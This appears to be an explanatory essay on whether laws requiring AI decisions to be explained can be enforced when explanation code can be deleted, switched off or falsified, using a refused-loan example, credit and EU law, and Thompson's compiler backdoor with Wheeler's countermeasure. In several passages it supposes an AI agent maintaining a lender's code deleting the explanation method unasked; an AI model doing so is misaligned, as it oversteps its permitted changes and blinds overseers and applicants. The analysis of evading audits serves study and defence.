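# Can a requirement that AI systems explain their decisions be enforced if the explanation code can be removed or altered?

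## What explanation requirements ask for and where the explanation code sits

An explanation requirement is a rule, in law or in a contract, that a system's decisions must come with reasons a person can understand. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and French law has given people some rights over automated decisions. Newer rules extend to hiring, housing, insurance and public benefits, where software now makes or influences many decisions.

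The reasons for an AI system's decisions usually come from software too. Explanation code is the software that produces, stores or displays those reasons. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the system and uses its decisions, and the developer is the organisation that builds it; one firm may be both. Anyone who can edit the explanation code may be able to delete it, switch it off or make it give false reasons. Whether that makes explanation requirements unenforceable depends a good deal on what they ask for and where the code sits in a working system.

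*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. A general account of how the system works does not qualify. The explanation should let an observer tell how much a given input influenced the result, so it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes or two different cases had the same one. For instance, a bank may properly rely on income, but a customer would have grounds for complaint if the bank gave income more weight in her case than in an apparently identical one.

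Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that US law varies widely in when it requires an explanation, but much less in what form the explanation takes. They argue that society generally asks for an explanation when a decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. Credit law is stricter, because it gives a refused applicant a right to reasons even if no one suspects an error.

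### One refused loan

A woman applies to an online lender for $12,000. The lender's model turns her application into a score between 0 and 100, and the lender refuses anyone below 60. She scores 52. The lender must now give her the main reasons. (The figures here are invented; the arrangement is a common one.)

The input data come first. The applicant types in her income, $3,200 a month, and how long she has held her job, 14 months. A credit bureau reports that she is using 85% of the limit on her cards. The applicant and the bureau can write to the inputs, and so can the lender's staff, who correct and complete applications by hand.

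The next part is the model, which the developer writes. It consists of a file of numbers fixed by training and a program that runs it. The lender may be unable to alter the model if the developer is an outside vendor that hosts it on its own machines. But if the lender holds a copy, any engineer with permission to install software can swap one version for another.

The explanation method takes the application and the score and returns a ranked list of factors. It normally sits beside the model, and the same engineers can edit it. The lending decision does not depend on it, because the model produces the score before the explanation method runs, and a refusal stands even if the method never runs. The lender cannot lend without the model, but it could remove the explanation method and go on lending exactly as before, at slightly lower cost.

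The audit log records inputs, decisions and explanations for later checking. Although the software adds entries automatically, the log is often less independent than it seems, because database administrators can usually change or erase entries unless someone has taken steps to prevent it.

The notice to the applicant comes last. A small program turns a factor code into a sentence such as "balances on revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits" and puts it in a letter. Compliance staff control the wording. An outside firm may send the letter, which US credit rules allow.

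When a lender hosts its own software, its staff can change every part of the chain. The applicant supplies some of the inputs and can read only the notice. If an AI agent maintains the lender's code, it can change whatever the engineers have given it write access to.

### Where the reasons come from

The easiest way to get reasons is from an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own workings are the explanation. Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that awards up to 40 points for low card use, 35 for time in the job and 25 for income. The applicant gets 15, 20 and 17, for a total of 52. People who only just pass average 20, 22 and 18, for a total of 60. She is 5 points behind them on card use, 2 on time in the job and 1 on income, so card use is the main reason for her lower score.

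This is close to a procedure in *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit refusal notices. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people at or just above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. With a scorecard, the explanation code needs only a few lines to sort the shortfalls and print the largest. Somebody can still tamper with those lines, but anyone who has the scorecard and the application can work out the true reasons by hand.

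A lender whose model combines thousands of decision trees, or runs a neural network, has no column of points to sort. It will generally use a post-hoc explanation, meaning reasons computed after the decision by a method separate from the model. A well-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME requires only a way to submit applications to the model and get back scores, without access to the model's internals.

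It begins by making up variants of the real application and running the model on each:

| Application | Card use | Months in job | Monthly income | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 85% | 14 | $3,200 | 52 |
| Lower card use | 75% | 14 | $3,200 | 58 |
| Higher card use | 95% | 14 | $3,200 | 48 |
| Longer in job | 85% | 20 | $3,200 | 54 |
| Shorter in job | 85% | 8 | $3,200 | 50 |
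| Higher income | 85% | 14 | $3,500 | 53 |
| Lower income | 85% | 14 | $2,900 | 51 |
| A very different person | 20% | 90 | $6,000 | 93 |

LIME then gives each variant a weight that drops steeply with distance from the real application. The six near variants get a lot of weight, and the very different person gets almost none. Finally, LIME fits a simple rule, here a weighted sum of the inputs, as closely as possible to the model's scores on the heavily weighted variants. If f(z) is the model's score for a variant z, g(z) the simple rule's score and w(z) the variant's weight, LIME picks the g that minimises the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², plus a penalty for using many factors.

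In the table, the score rises by 10 points when card use falls from 95% to 75%, or 5 points for every 10 percentage points. Twelve more months in the job add 4 points, or 2 for every six months. An extra $600 of income adds 2, or 1 for every $300. The rule therefore starts from about 52 and adds 5 for each 10 percentage points of card use below 85%, 2 for each six months in the job beyond 14 months, and 1 for each $300 of income above $3,200. A real run works in much the same way, but it draws thousands of variants at random and changes several inputs at once.

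The rule is accurate only for applicants similar to this one. For card use of 75%, it gives 57, close to the model's 58. For the very different person, it gives about 119, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

Turning the rule into reasons takes one more step, which is choosing whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose that people who just pass average 75% card use, 20 months in the job and an income of $3,500. Under the rule, the applicant loses 5 points to them on card use, 2 on time in the job and 1 on income, the same ranking as the scorecard gave. Suppose also that all applicants average 80% card use, 38 months in the job and $3,200. Compared with them, she loses 2.5 points on card use and 8 on time in the job, so time in the job becomes the leading reason. Both comparisons have a counterpart in the CFPB comment. A lender could therefore switch between them by editing a single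 setting, changing what thousands of people read in their notices without obviously breaking any legal rule.

The remaining source of explanations is a model's own written account. A lender might have a large language model read the whole file and write a decision with a paragraph of reasons. The same network generates both the decision and the paragraph, so there is no separate explanation program to remove. The explanation code is mostly the lender's written instruction to the model, plus any software that trims and stores the reply. Changing "give your reasons" to "choose reasons from the approved list" could alter every explanation while leaving most of the decisions unchanged. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions afterwards, and whether models are more accurate is a question for later.

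### Four ways the explanation can fail

A faithful explanation names what actually caused the decision. Suppose the loan was refused because of card use. The explanation can then go wrong in four ways involving the code, some of which an outsider could notice much more easily than others.

The crudest change to the explanation code is to delete it. Loan refusals then go out with no reasons or with a stock phrase such as "you did not meet our lending criteria". Each refused applicant has evidence of the failure, and a regulator who collects ten letters will see it.

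With selective switch-off, the explanation code stays in place but skips some cases. For example, an engineer adds a condition so that the code runs only for loans above $15,000, perhaps just to save computing time. An applicant who asks for $12,000 then gets a stock phrase, while an inspector who submits a test application for $20,000 gets a full and accurate notice. The inspector would find the gap only through a complaint from an affected applicant or a check that covers every kind of case.

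Substitution replaces a true reason with a false one somewhere between the explanation method and the letter. Suppose the lender also issues credit cards and would rather not encourage its customers to use them less. One line added to the notice program changes "card balances too high" to "time in present job". The applicant gets a specific, well-formed and believable letter. She waits six months, applies again with her card balances as high as before, scores 54, and is refused again. She could not have detected the substitution from either letter. Somebody would have to compare the letter with the model, or at least with an untouched log.

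An explanation method can become out of date without anyone tampering with it. In March the lender installs a retrained model that puts heavy weight on missed phone bills. Nobody updates the explanation method, which keeps testing its variants against the January model. The new model rejects the applicant because she missed a phone bill, but her notice still names card use. A check that the explanation code is unaltered would find nothing wrong, even though the notice is false.

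An interpretable model's explanations are less likely to go stale, as long as the program that prints them reads the points from the scorecard currently in use. An explanation written by the deciding model itself cannot go stale in this way. In both cases, someone can still delete the explanation, switch it off or substitute another.

### What the laws demand

Laws can respond to these failures by requiring a result (a true statement to the applicant), records from which someone can reconstruct what happened, or particular code in the system. Most current and forthcoming laws require results and records.

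US credit law sets the strictest requirements for the explanation itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB comment, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant would not understand how a factor relates to creditworthiness; the comment's example is the age of her car. If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it. If a scoring system and a human reviewer both assess the application,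 the reasons must come from the stage she failed.

The requirement is otherwise light. The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, though according to the comment, giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative.

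Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the notice and the stated reasons, for 25 months in the case of consumer loans. It does not require any explanation code, and a lender could comply by writing the reasons by hand. All four failures would still produce breaches, including staleness, because the stated reasons must be the actual ones. The CFPB also issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on refusals that rest on complex algorithms. The duty comes from the regulation and does not depend on whether those circulars still stand. The official comment, as published in August 2026, retains the wording on actual reasons.

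The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is broader and vaguer. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the operator must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Scholars disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice found one in Article 15 in a 2025 case on credit scoring.

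For the refused loan, much depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. If an employee really weighs the application and decides, Article 22 may not apply, in which case the firmest part of the duty under Article 15 would not apply either. Where the duty does apply, it requires the lender to provide information, but neither article prescribes any explanation code or form of log.

Colorado has recently moved away from requiring reasons. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required operators to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals and replaces that act and covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in lending, employment, housing, insurance and several other fields. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused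 on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay the start date.

Under the new law, the lender must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the automated system's role in it within 30 days of the refusal. She can then ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The lender does not have to give her a list of the main factors. However, she can ask for a human to review the decision, so far as this is commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, so someone must be able to produce them. A federal credit notice satisfies both laws if it also contains what Colorado requires.

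Colorado has firmer rules on records. Developers and operators must keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. For developers, these include version identifiers and logs of changes; for operators, they only "may" include them. Developers must also notify operators of material updates, including changes to software, model parameters and default settings. These provisions help prevent stale explanations, because a lender that knows the model changed in March has no good excuse for explaining the January version. They are weaker against substitution, because a lender that conceals the true factor but correctly describes the system's role may have met Colorado's notice duty while breaching the federal one.

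The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains one provision on results and another on software. Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must provide them if it relied on one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the decision significantly affects the person, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so it covers the loan. Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Like the American rule, it requires an explanation but does not mention the code that produces it.

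The Act does not make clear when Article 86 begins to bind lenders. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The amendments leave Article 86 unchanged, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The amended transition rule also supports the later date. It exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service by then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, and gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A private lender therefore probably has no duty under Article 86 before December 2027, and one whose older system has not changed significantly may have none after that date either.

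Article 12 has a clearer date. It is in the part of the Act that applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It is also the only one of these provisions that regulates the software itself. It requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. These are events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, or to monitor the system in use, and Article 12 does not list reasons among them. Companion articles require developers and operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks to keep them under their own record-keeping rules. A log that included the time, the inputs and the score of 52 but did not mention card use would probably comply.

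## The argument that an explanation mandate can be edited away

Regulation B and the GDPR tell a lender what an applicant is entitled to learn and leave the choice of software to the lender. That freedom gives a sceptic an opening. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. An operator that makes thousands of decisions a day meets an explanation requirement by running code.
2. Whoever controls the machine can edit the code on it.
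3. The edit costs very little, and people outside the organisation may have no way of seeing it.
4. So the requirement holds only for those who are willing to obey it.

The first premise concerns what firms do. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* describes companies that put an "explainability layer" between an older system and an AI agent, because rebuilding the older system to be transparent may be impossible. Such a layer is usually as easy to remove as it is to add.

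The second premise is true of a lender that hosts its own software. If a vendor supplies both the score and the reasons, the vendor has most of the power to edit.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the refused-loan case, adding one line to the notice program was enough to replace card use with time in the job in the stated reasons. The lender's own managers might miss such a line too. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the software firm SPRYFOX, said in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026) that firms monitor their models for drift and performance but almost never measure explainability. That is one practitioner's impression, but if it is right, this monitoring would not detect an edit that leaves the scores unchanged.

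Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has made a similar argument about another rule. When Linux kernel developers were discussing guidelines for contributions made with AI tools in January 2026, one of them wanted to address the flood of poor machine-written patches. Torvalds (2026) replied in the thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* that people who send such patches will not label them. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote. The fourth premise is the same claim applied to explanation requirements. But a kernel contributor who leaves off a label risks little more than a rejected patch, whereas a lender that sends out false reasons is breaking federal law.

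### Who makes the edit

The argument has three versions, depending on whether the operator, a third party or the system itself changes the code. Some pose a much bigger problem for a regulator than others.

An operator can edit the explanation code and often has a motive, such as hiding an embarrassing factor or saving computing time. But a regulator can identify and find the operator, which also has a legal duty to keep records. The operator is rarely one person. Somebody asked for the extra line in the notice program, somebody else wrote it, and the firm's version history may show both. The edit stays hidden only if all of these people keep quiet and the regulator doesn't obtain the history.

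The third-party version of the argument concerns openly released models, whose files of numbers anyone can download. In *Politicians can't change math*, Jeremy Howard (2024), a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, attacked a California bill, SB 1047, on the grounds that "a released model can be changed". By his account, the bill would have required developers to assure, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone altered up to 25% of its numbers. Howard replied that altering fewer than 0.1% of them can change a model's behaviour completely. He compared the bill to making a microwave manufacturer liable for ovens that other people had modified. Howard was writing about dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to explanations, because a developer who ships a model with explanation code cannot promise that the next user will keep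 it.

Openly released image generators are a real example of software whose safeguards users can alter. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to the public on 22 August 2022, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). The package included a safety classifier that removed undesirable images by default. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the classifier's parameters, and the licence made them responsible for legal and ethical use. ActuIA noted that users could also disable the classifier entirely. Even before the official release, people had used a leaked copy of the model to make pornographic scenes and nude pictures of public figures. Users could likewise alter or disable code that stamps a mark on the pictures, because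 they run the program themselves.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, accepted that some people would misuse the model. According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, he argued that free availability would also let the community develop countermeasures. The licence was a weak safeguard. Frederik Hvilshøj (2023), machine learning lead at the software company Encord, pointed out in a Fortune commentary that licensors would have to watch every use of their open-source code, which is impractical. He looked to governments for enforcement instead.

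For version 2, Stability AI removed pornographic material from the training data, which made the model itself worse at producing such images, Fortune (2022) reported. A user cannot undo that by turning off a filter, but Howard's point still applies, because anyone with the model's weights can train it further. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation method can be removed as easily as the filter, while removing the explanation from an interpretable model means replacing the model.

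The parallel is imperfect, though. People turned off the filter to get the pictures it blocked, but someone who runs an open model at home gains little by deleting its explanations and generally owes nobody one anyway. A business that downloads the same model and uses it to refuse loans may have a motive, but it is then a lender under credit law, whoever wrote its software. The third-party version of the argument is therefore a serious objection to any rule that makes developers guarantee explanations in other people's copies, but a much weaker objection to rules about how a decision-maker treats applicants. Howard himself proposed that the law regulate the use of AI, or hold developers responsible only for unmodified models. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he had argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or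 counterproductive.

In the last version of the argument, the AI system makes the edit. An agent that maintains the lender's code might delete the explanation method without being asked, because it slows the service down. A fine can only give the lender a reason to limit and check the agent's changes, since it cannot deter the agent as it deters a lender. The sceptic's premises do not settle whether systems that can modify themselves will delete their explanation code unasked, which is an empirical question.

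### Clean source code, altered program

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an inspector who reads the lender's code will find any edit. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, undermined this assumption in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published in August 1984.

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs, and hardly anyone can read those. The compiler is also a program with its own source code. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so programmers had to use the old version to compile each new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this circularity to build an attack in three stages.

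He began with an old student puzzle, which is to write a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can carry any amount of extra material that gets copied too.

A compiler can hold information that is missing from its source. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept "\v" as a symbol for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler has no rule for "\v", so the new source code cannot define the symbol in terms of itself. The programmer instead writes the character's number, 11, compiles that version and installs it. The source can then replace 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler translates it correctly. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

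In the third stage Thompson added two pieces of malicious code to the compiler. One looked for the source of the Unix login program and mistranslated it so that login would accept a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this code. The other piece looked for the source of the compiler itself and used the self-copying trick to insert both pieces into the compiled version. Thompson compiled and installed this compiler, then deleted both pieces from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with it got another compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

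The same attack would work on the refused loan. An inspector asks for the source code of the notice program and finds that it correctly prints the largest shortfall. She has the lender compile it again while she watches. If the lender's compiler contains a rule for this program, the new copy will still print "time in present job" where it should print card use. If the program were written in an interpreted language, one that another program executes directly, the rule could be hidden in the interpreter instead.

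A dishonest lender would have little reason to use Thompson's attack, because it could show the inspector one version of the notice program and run another. The attack matters more for an honest lender, which might send out false reasons because someone had tampered with its tools before it received them. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He warned that he could have attacked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode instead of a compiler, and that such bugs are harder to find at each lower level.

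Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson. David A. Wheeler wrote that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, that he also altered the tool they could have used to inspect the executable, and that nobody ever detected the attack. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, relays a story from forum posts in which a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in the malicious code. Forum posts are weak evidence, but the story illustrates how a bug could expose a hidden edit.

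*Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) presents the lecture as a case for treating important systems as untrustworthy and surrounding them with independent technical and procedural limits. Thompson himself ended the lecture by discussing teenage hackers, and he looked to law and social stigma for a remedy rather than to better code. He said that breaking into a computer should carry the same disgrace as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the neighbour left the door unlocked.

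### Wheeler's reply

For two decades security specialists mostly assumed that the attack had no defence, as Bruce Schneier remarked in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. He was drawing attention to a practical check that Wheeler, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, had published in 2005 as *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler credited the basic idea to a short 1998 post by Henry Spencer.

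The check needs a second compiler, preferably one with a quite separate history. Call the suspect compiler's executable A, its published source code S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A.
2. Compile S with T. Call the resulting executable B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
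4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

The first step shows only that the compiler can reproduce itself. Thompson's compromised compiler should pass, because it reinserts its malicious code every time. (If the story about the growing file is true, his would have failed even here.)

B's internal code will normally look very different from A's, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A is clean, A and B are both translations of S, so they should give the same output for the same input. The first step showed that A produces a copy of itself when given S, so B's output from S, which is C, should also match A. If A contains malicious code that is missing from S, neither B nor C will contain it, and the comparison will fail. The comparison can also fail for an innocent reason, such as an embedded timestamp, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove tampering.

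To beat the check, an attacker would also have to subvert T in a way that affects this compilation. The defender can choose or write T after the attack. T can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. The compiler that produced A must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

Wheeler's 2005 method covered only compilers that compile themselves. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) extended it to compilers built by a different compiler, gave a formal proof, and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately malicious.

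Passing Wheeler's check shows that the source code matches the executable, but not that the program is harmless. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft Visual Studio that quietly added data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. The check would not typically catch this, but it does let people go back to reading source code, which they know how to do.

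Another security researcher, Gadi Evron (2009), objected in a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's dissertation that the chain of trust extends beyond the compiler, and that eventually one has to take something on faith. Wheeler answered that the word "compiler" can reasonably cover many of the other components. He concedes that hardware is harder, because comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and chip makers often have no legal right to know everything on their own chips.

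A regulator can partly answer the sceptic's case for explanation code. If she has both the source and the executable of the notice program, she can compile the source with a compiler she has checked, using the lender's settings, and compare the result with the lender's executable. If they match, any substitution must be visible in the source. She cannot do this for a neural network, because nobody can read trained numbers as they would read source code. The comparison also does not show whether the lender runs that executable after she leaves. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which software it is running, is supposed to show this.

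### The case for requiring explanations anyway

Some people in software still want explanation requirements. In *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable*, Martin Fowler (2024), a programmer who has written books on software design, proposed the general principle that "decisions made by software must be explainable". Avis had charged him a one-way fee of more than 150% of the rental cost, although he had returned the car to the airport where he collected it. Avis rejected his appeal, and its agent could not tell him why. He got the money back only after American Express stepped in.

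Fowler would apply the principle mainly to disputes, rather than require a full justification for every hotel price. He would also restrict AI tools whose decisions nobody can yet explain. A person who decides with a computer's help must be able to give reasons without citing the computer's suggestion.

He does not discuss operators who remove the explanation code, but his example applies to them. If the customer wins whenever the company cannot explain itself, a company that deletes its explanation code will lose disputes, even if no inspector finds the edit. The rule gives much less protection against a false reason. If the agent had told Fowler that the system recorded a different return location, he would have had something to contest. A vaguer story, such as a seasonal charge, might have persuaded him to pay.

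A supporter of a requirement can also concede much of the sceptic's case. Any such law might be too broad or full of loopholes, firms and regulators would argue about what counts as an adequate explanation, and nobody could guarantee accuracy or enforcement. Partial compliance could still make systems modestly more transparent. It would also raise costs most for systems whose workings people cannot follow, which a supporter may count as a benefit. This case is lukewarm, but it includes a useful suggestion to test the system by varying its inputs, as LIME does, instead of relying on its explanations. Such a test bypasses the operator's explanation code, so it works even if someone has edited that code, but the tester needs access to the same model that decides real cases.

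The US Senate's plans for AI raised a different doubt about enforcement. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, made explainability one of the more concrete parts of his SAFE Innovation Framework, though he admitted that it was among the hardest technical problems in the field. TIME reported researchers' reactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress should demand explainable systems and leave the choice of tools to developers. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard saw gaps between what policymakers expected and what was technically possible. Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, predicted that a general requirement would either stifle innovation or end up like the GDPR, "where it's stated but in practice it isn't enforced".

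Hooker worried that developers of the most complex systems would be unable to comply, so regulators would make exceptions or ignore violations. The sceptic worries about operators who could comply but choose not to. Either problem could make a law ineffective, but they need different remedies. Hooker's comparison has also weakened somewhat since the EU court's 2025 ruling on the GDPR.

There was disagreement about how often compliance is really impossible. In a statement for Schumer's forum on AI, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described 2HELPS2B, an interpretable model for critically ill patients that neurologists can understand and troubleshoot. She said it was as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same data. In another statement, Michael Capps stressed that nobody can explain a neural network's predictions by referring back to its training data. Both can be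 right, and a lender has a poor excuse for giving no reasons where an interpretable model works as well.

### From "can be edited" to "cannot be enforced"

The sceptic's first two premises alone do not show that an explanation requirement is unenforceable. People can also alter their tax returns, yet tax law can be enforced. The requirement becomes unenforceable only if changes to the explanation also go undetected or unpunished.

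Let g be what an operator gains from the edit, p the chance that someone detects and proves it, and F the total cost to the operator if they do. An operator that cares only about money will leave the code alone when p × F is greater than g. Suppose, with invented figures, that false reasons would earn the lender $200,000 and exposure would cost it $5 million. The lender should comply if it puts the chance of exposure above 4%. If that chance is 0.5%, the cost of exposure would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. The sceptic is in effect claiming that p or F is close to zero, which has to be shown case by case.

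Enforcement therefore depends first on whether anyone can detect the edit. If a lender deletes the explanation code entirely, the missing explanations are visible in its letters. Detecting an edit that falsifies only some explanations depends largely on how many decisions an inspector can check. Suppose she draws 60 refusals at random and can tell for each whether the stated reason is true. If the lender has falsified 5% of its notices, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.95. If it has falsified only 1%, her chance falls to about 45%, though the lender also gains less from falsifying so few.

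That calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a false reason, which may be the harder problem. TIME reported that explanation tools often contradict each other, with one attributing a refusal to the applicant's credit rating and another to her income. In the refused loan, two permitted comparisons gave different leading reasons, so a lender accused of substitution could say that its method produced the other answer. Language models make false reasons harder to recognise because they write plausible accounts whether or not those accounts are true. Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself* argues that AI companies already meet explainability obligations with documents of this kind.

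If AI systems make such edits themselves, p changes again, because the operator may not know that the explanations are false and there may be no engineer who remembers adding the line. How likely AI systems are to do this depends on what current systems do when they have write access to their own explanation code.

The penalty F is uncertain too. A penalty deters only if regulators impose it and it is large compared with what the operator gained. Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests on its diesel cars for years, even though the law forbade it, so a heavy legal penalty does not always stop an operator from editing the explanation code.

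## The argument that the duty binds the operator and not the code

Many lawyers would answer the sceptic that an explanation requirement is a duty on an organisation, and that explanation code is only one way of performing it. A lender that deletes the code and sends letters without reasons is in breach as soon as the reasons are due. The deletion is no excuse, because the lender chose to produce the reasons that way.

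Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, placed the duty on the operator in his office's interim account of that year's fines, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). He said that whoever runs software that makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for those decisions in understandable terms. He did not specify how the operator should produce the explanation.

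A sceptic can accept that the duty binds the operator and still ask how anyone would discover a breach. Lawyers answer, in part, that the operator often has to prove its own compliance, keep records and let inspectors in.

### Proof, records and access

Under the GDPR, an operator must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data transparently. If someone who was refused a loan complains that she got no meaningful information about the decision, the data protection authority can ask the lender for the explanation without having to find the deleted code. A lender that has none will struggle to show that it complied, whatever happened to its software.

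American credit law gives the applicant less help. If she sues over a false reason, she normally has to prove that it was false, and most of the proof is in the lender's files. Regulation B requires the lender to keep some of those files for 25 months. If the lender learns that it is under investigation or has been sued, it must keep the relevant records until the matter is over. In federal court, if a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and did so to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party. A lender that wipes its audit log after a complaint arrives may therefore damage its case more than the log would have.

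Neither rule helps much if the record was never created. Regulation B does not clearly require the lender to keep the model that produced the score. An inspector who arrives in June may find the letter and application from January but not the model used at the time to compare them with.

Inspectors have fairly strong powers on paper. A European data protection authority can order an operator to hand over any information it needs, and can get access to premises and equipment under national procedural rules. Once the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, authorities can also get source code under that Act. The authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary for checking the Act's technical requirements, and testing and documents must have proved insufficient. Those requirements include the automatic logging in Article 12 but not the right to an explanation in Article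 86, so an inspector could more easily justify a request for the logging code than for the program that writes the explanation letters.

### When the operator blames the AI

If an AI agent that maintains the lender's systems deletes the explanation method, the lender might say that nobody at the firm decided anything. California has ruled out one form of this defence. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants in civil actions who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and relates it to a 1979 IBM observation that computers cannot be held accountable, so responsibility has to rest with the people and firms behind them.

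AB 316, now Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, leaves defendants every other affirmative defence. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The lender could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected a maintenance agent to delete a notice program, or that the vendor had configured the agent badly. The foreseeability argument will be harder to make once such a deletion has become widely known.

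The plaintiff must also have suffered a harm, and a missing reason may not be enough by itself. She has a better case if the missing or false reason led her, for example, to spend six months fixing the wrong problem before reapplying.

Regulation B also excuses a faulty notice that results from an inadvertent error, which may be mechanical, electronic or clerical. But the lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A lender that gave an agent write access to its notice program and never checked the letters would struggle to show this.

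The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently, though its managers need not have known of the breach. So an operator does not automatically answer for everything its software does, on either side of the Atlantic. Much will depend on which precautions a court thinks a sensible firm would have taken before letting software edit other software.

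### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case on explanations began when a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator refused because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, CK's credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

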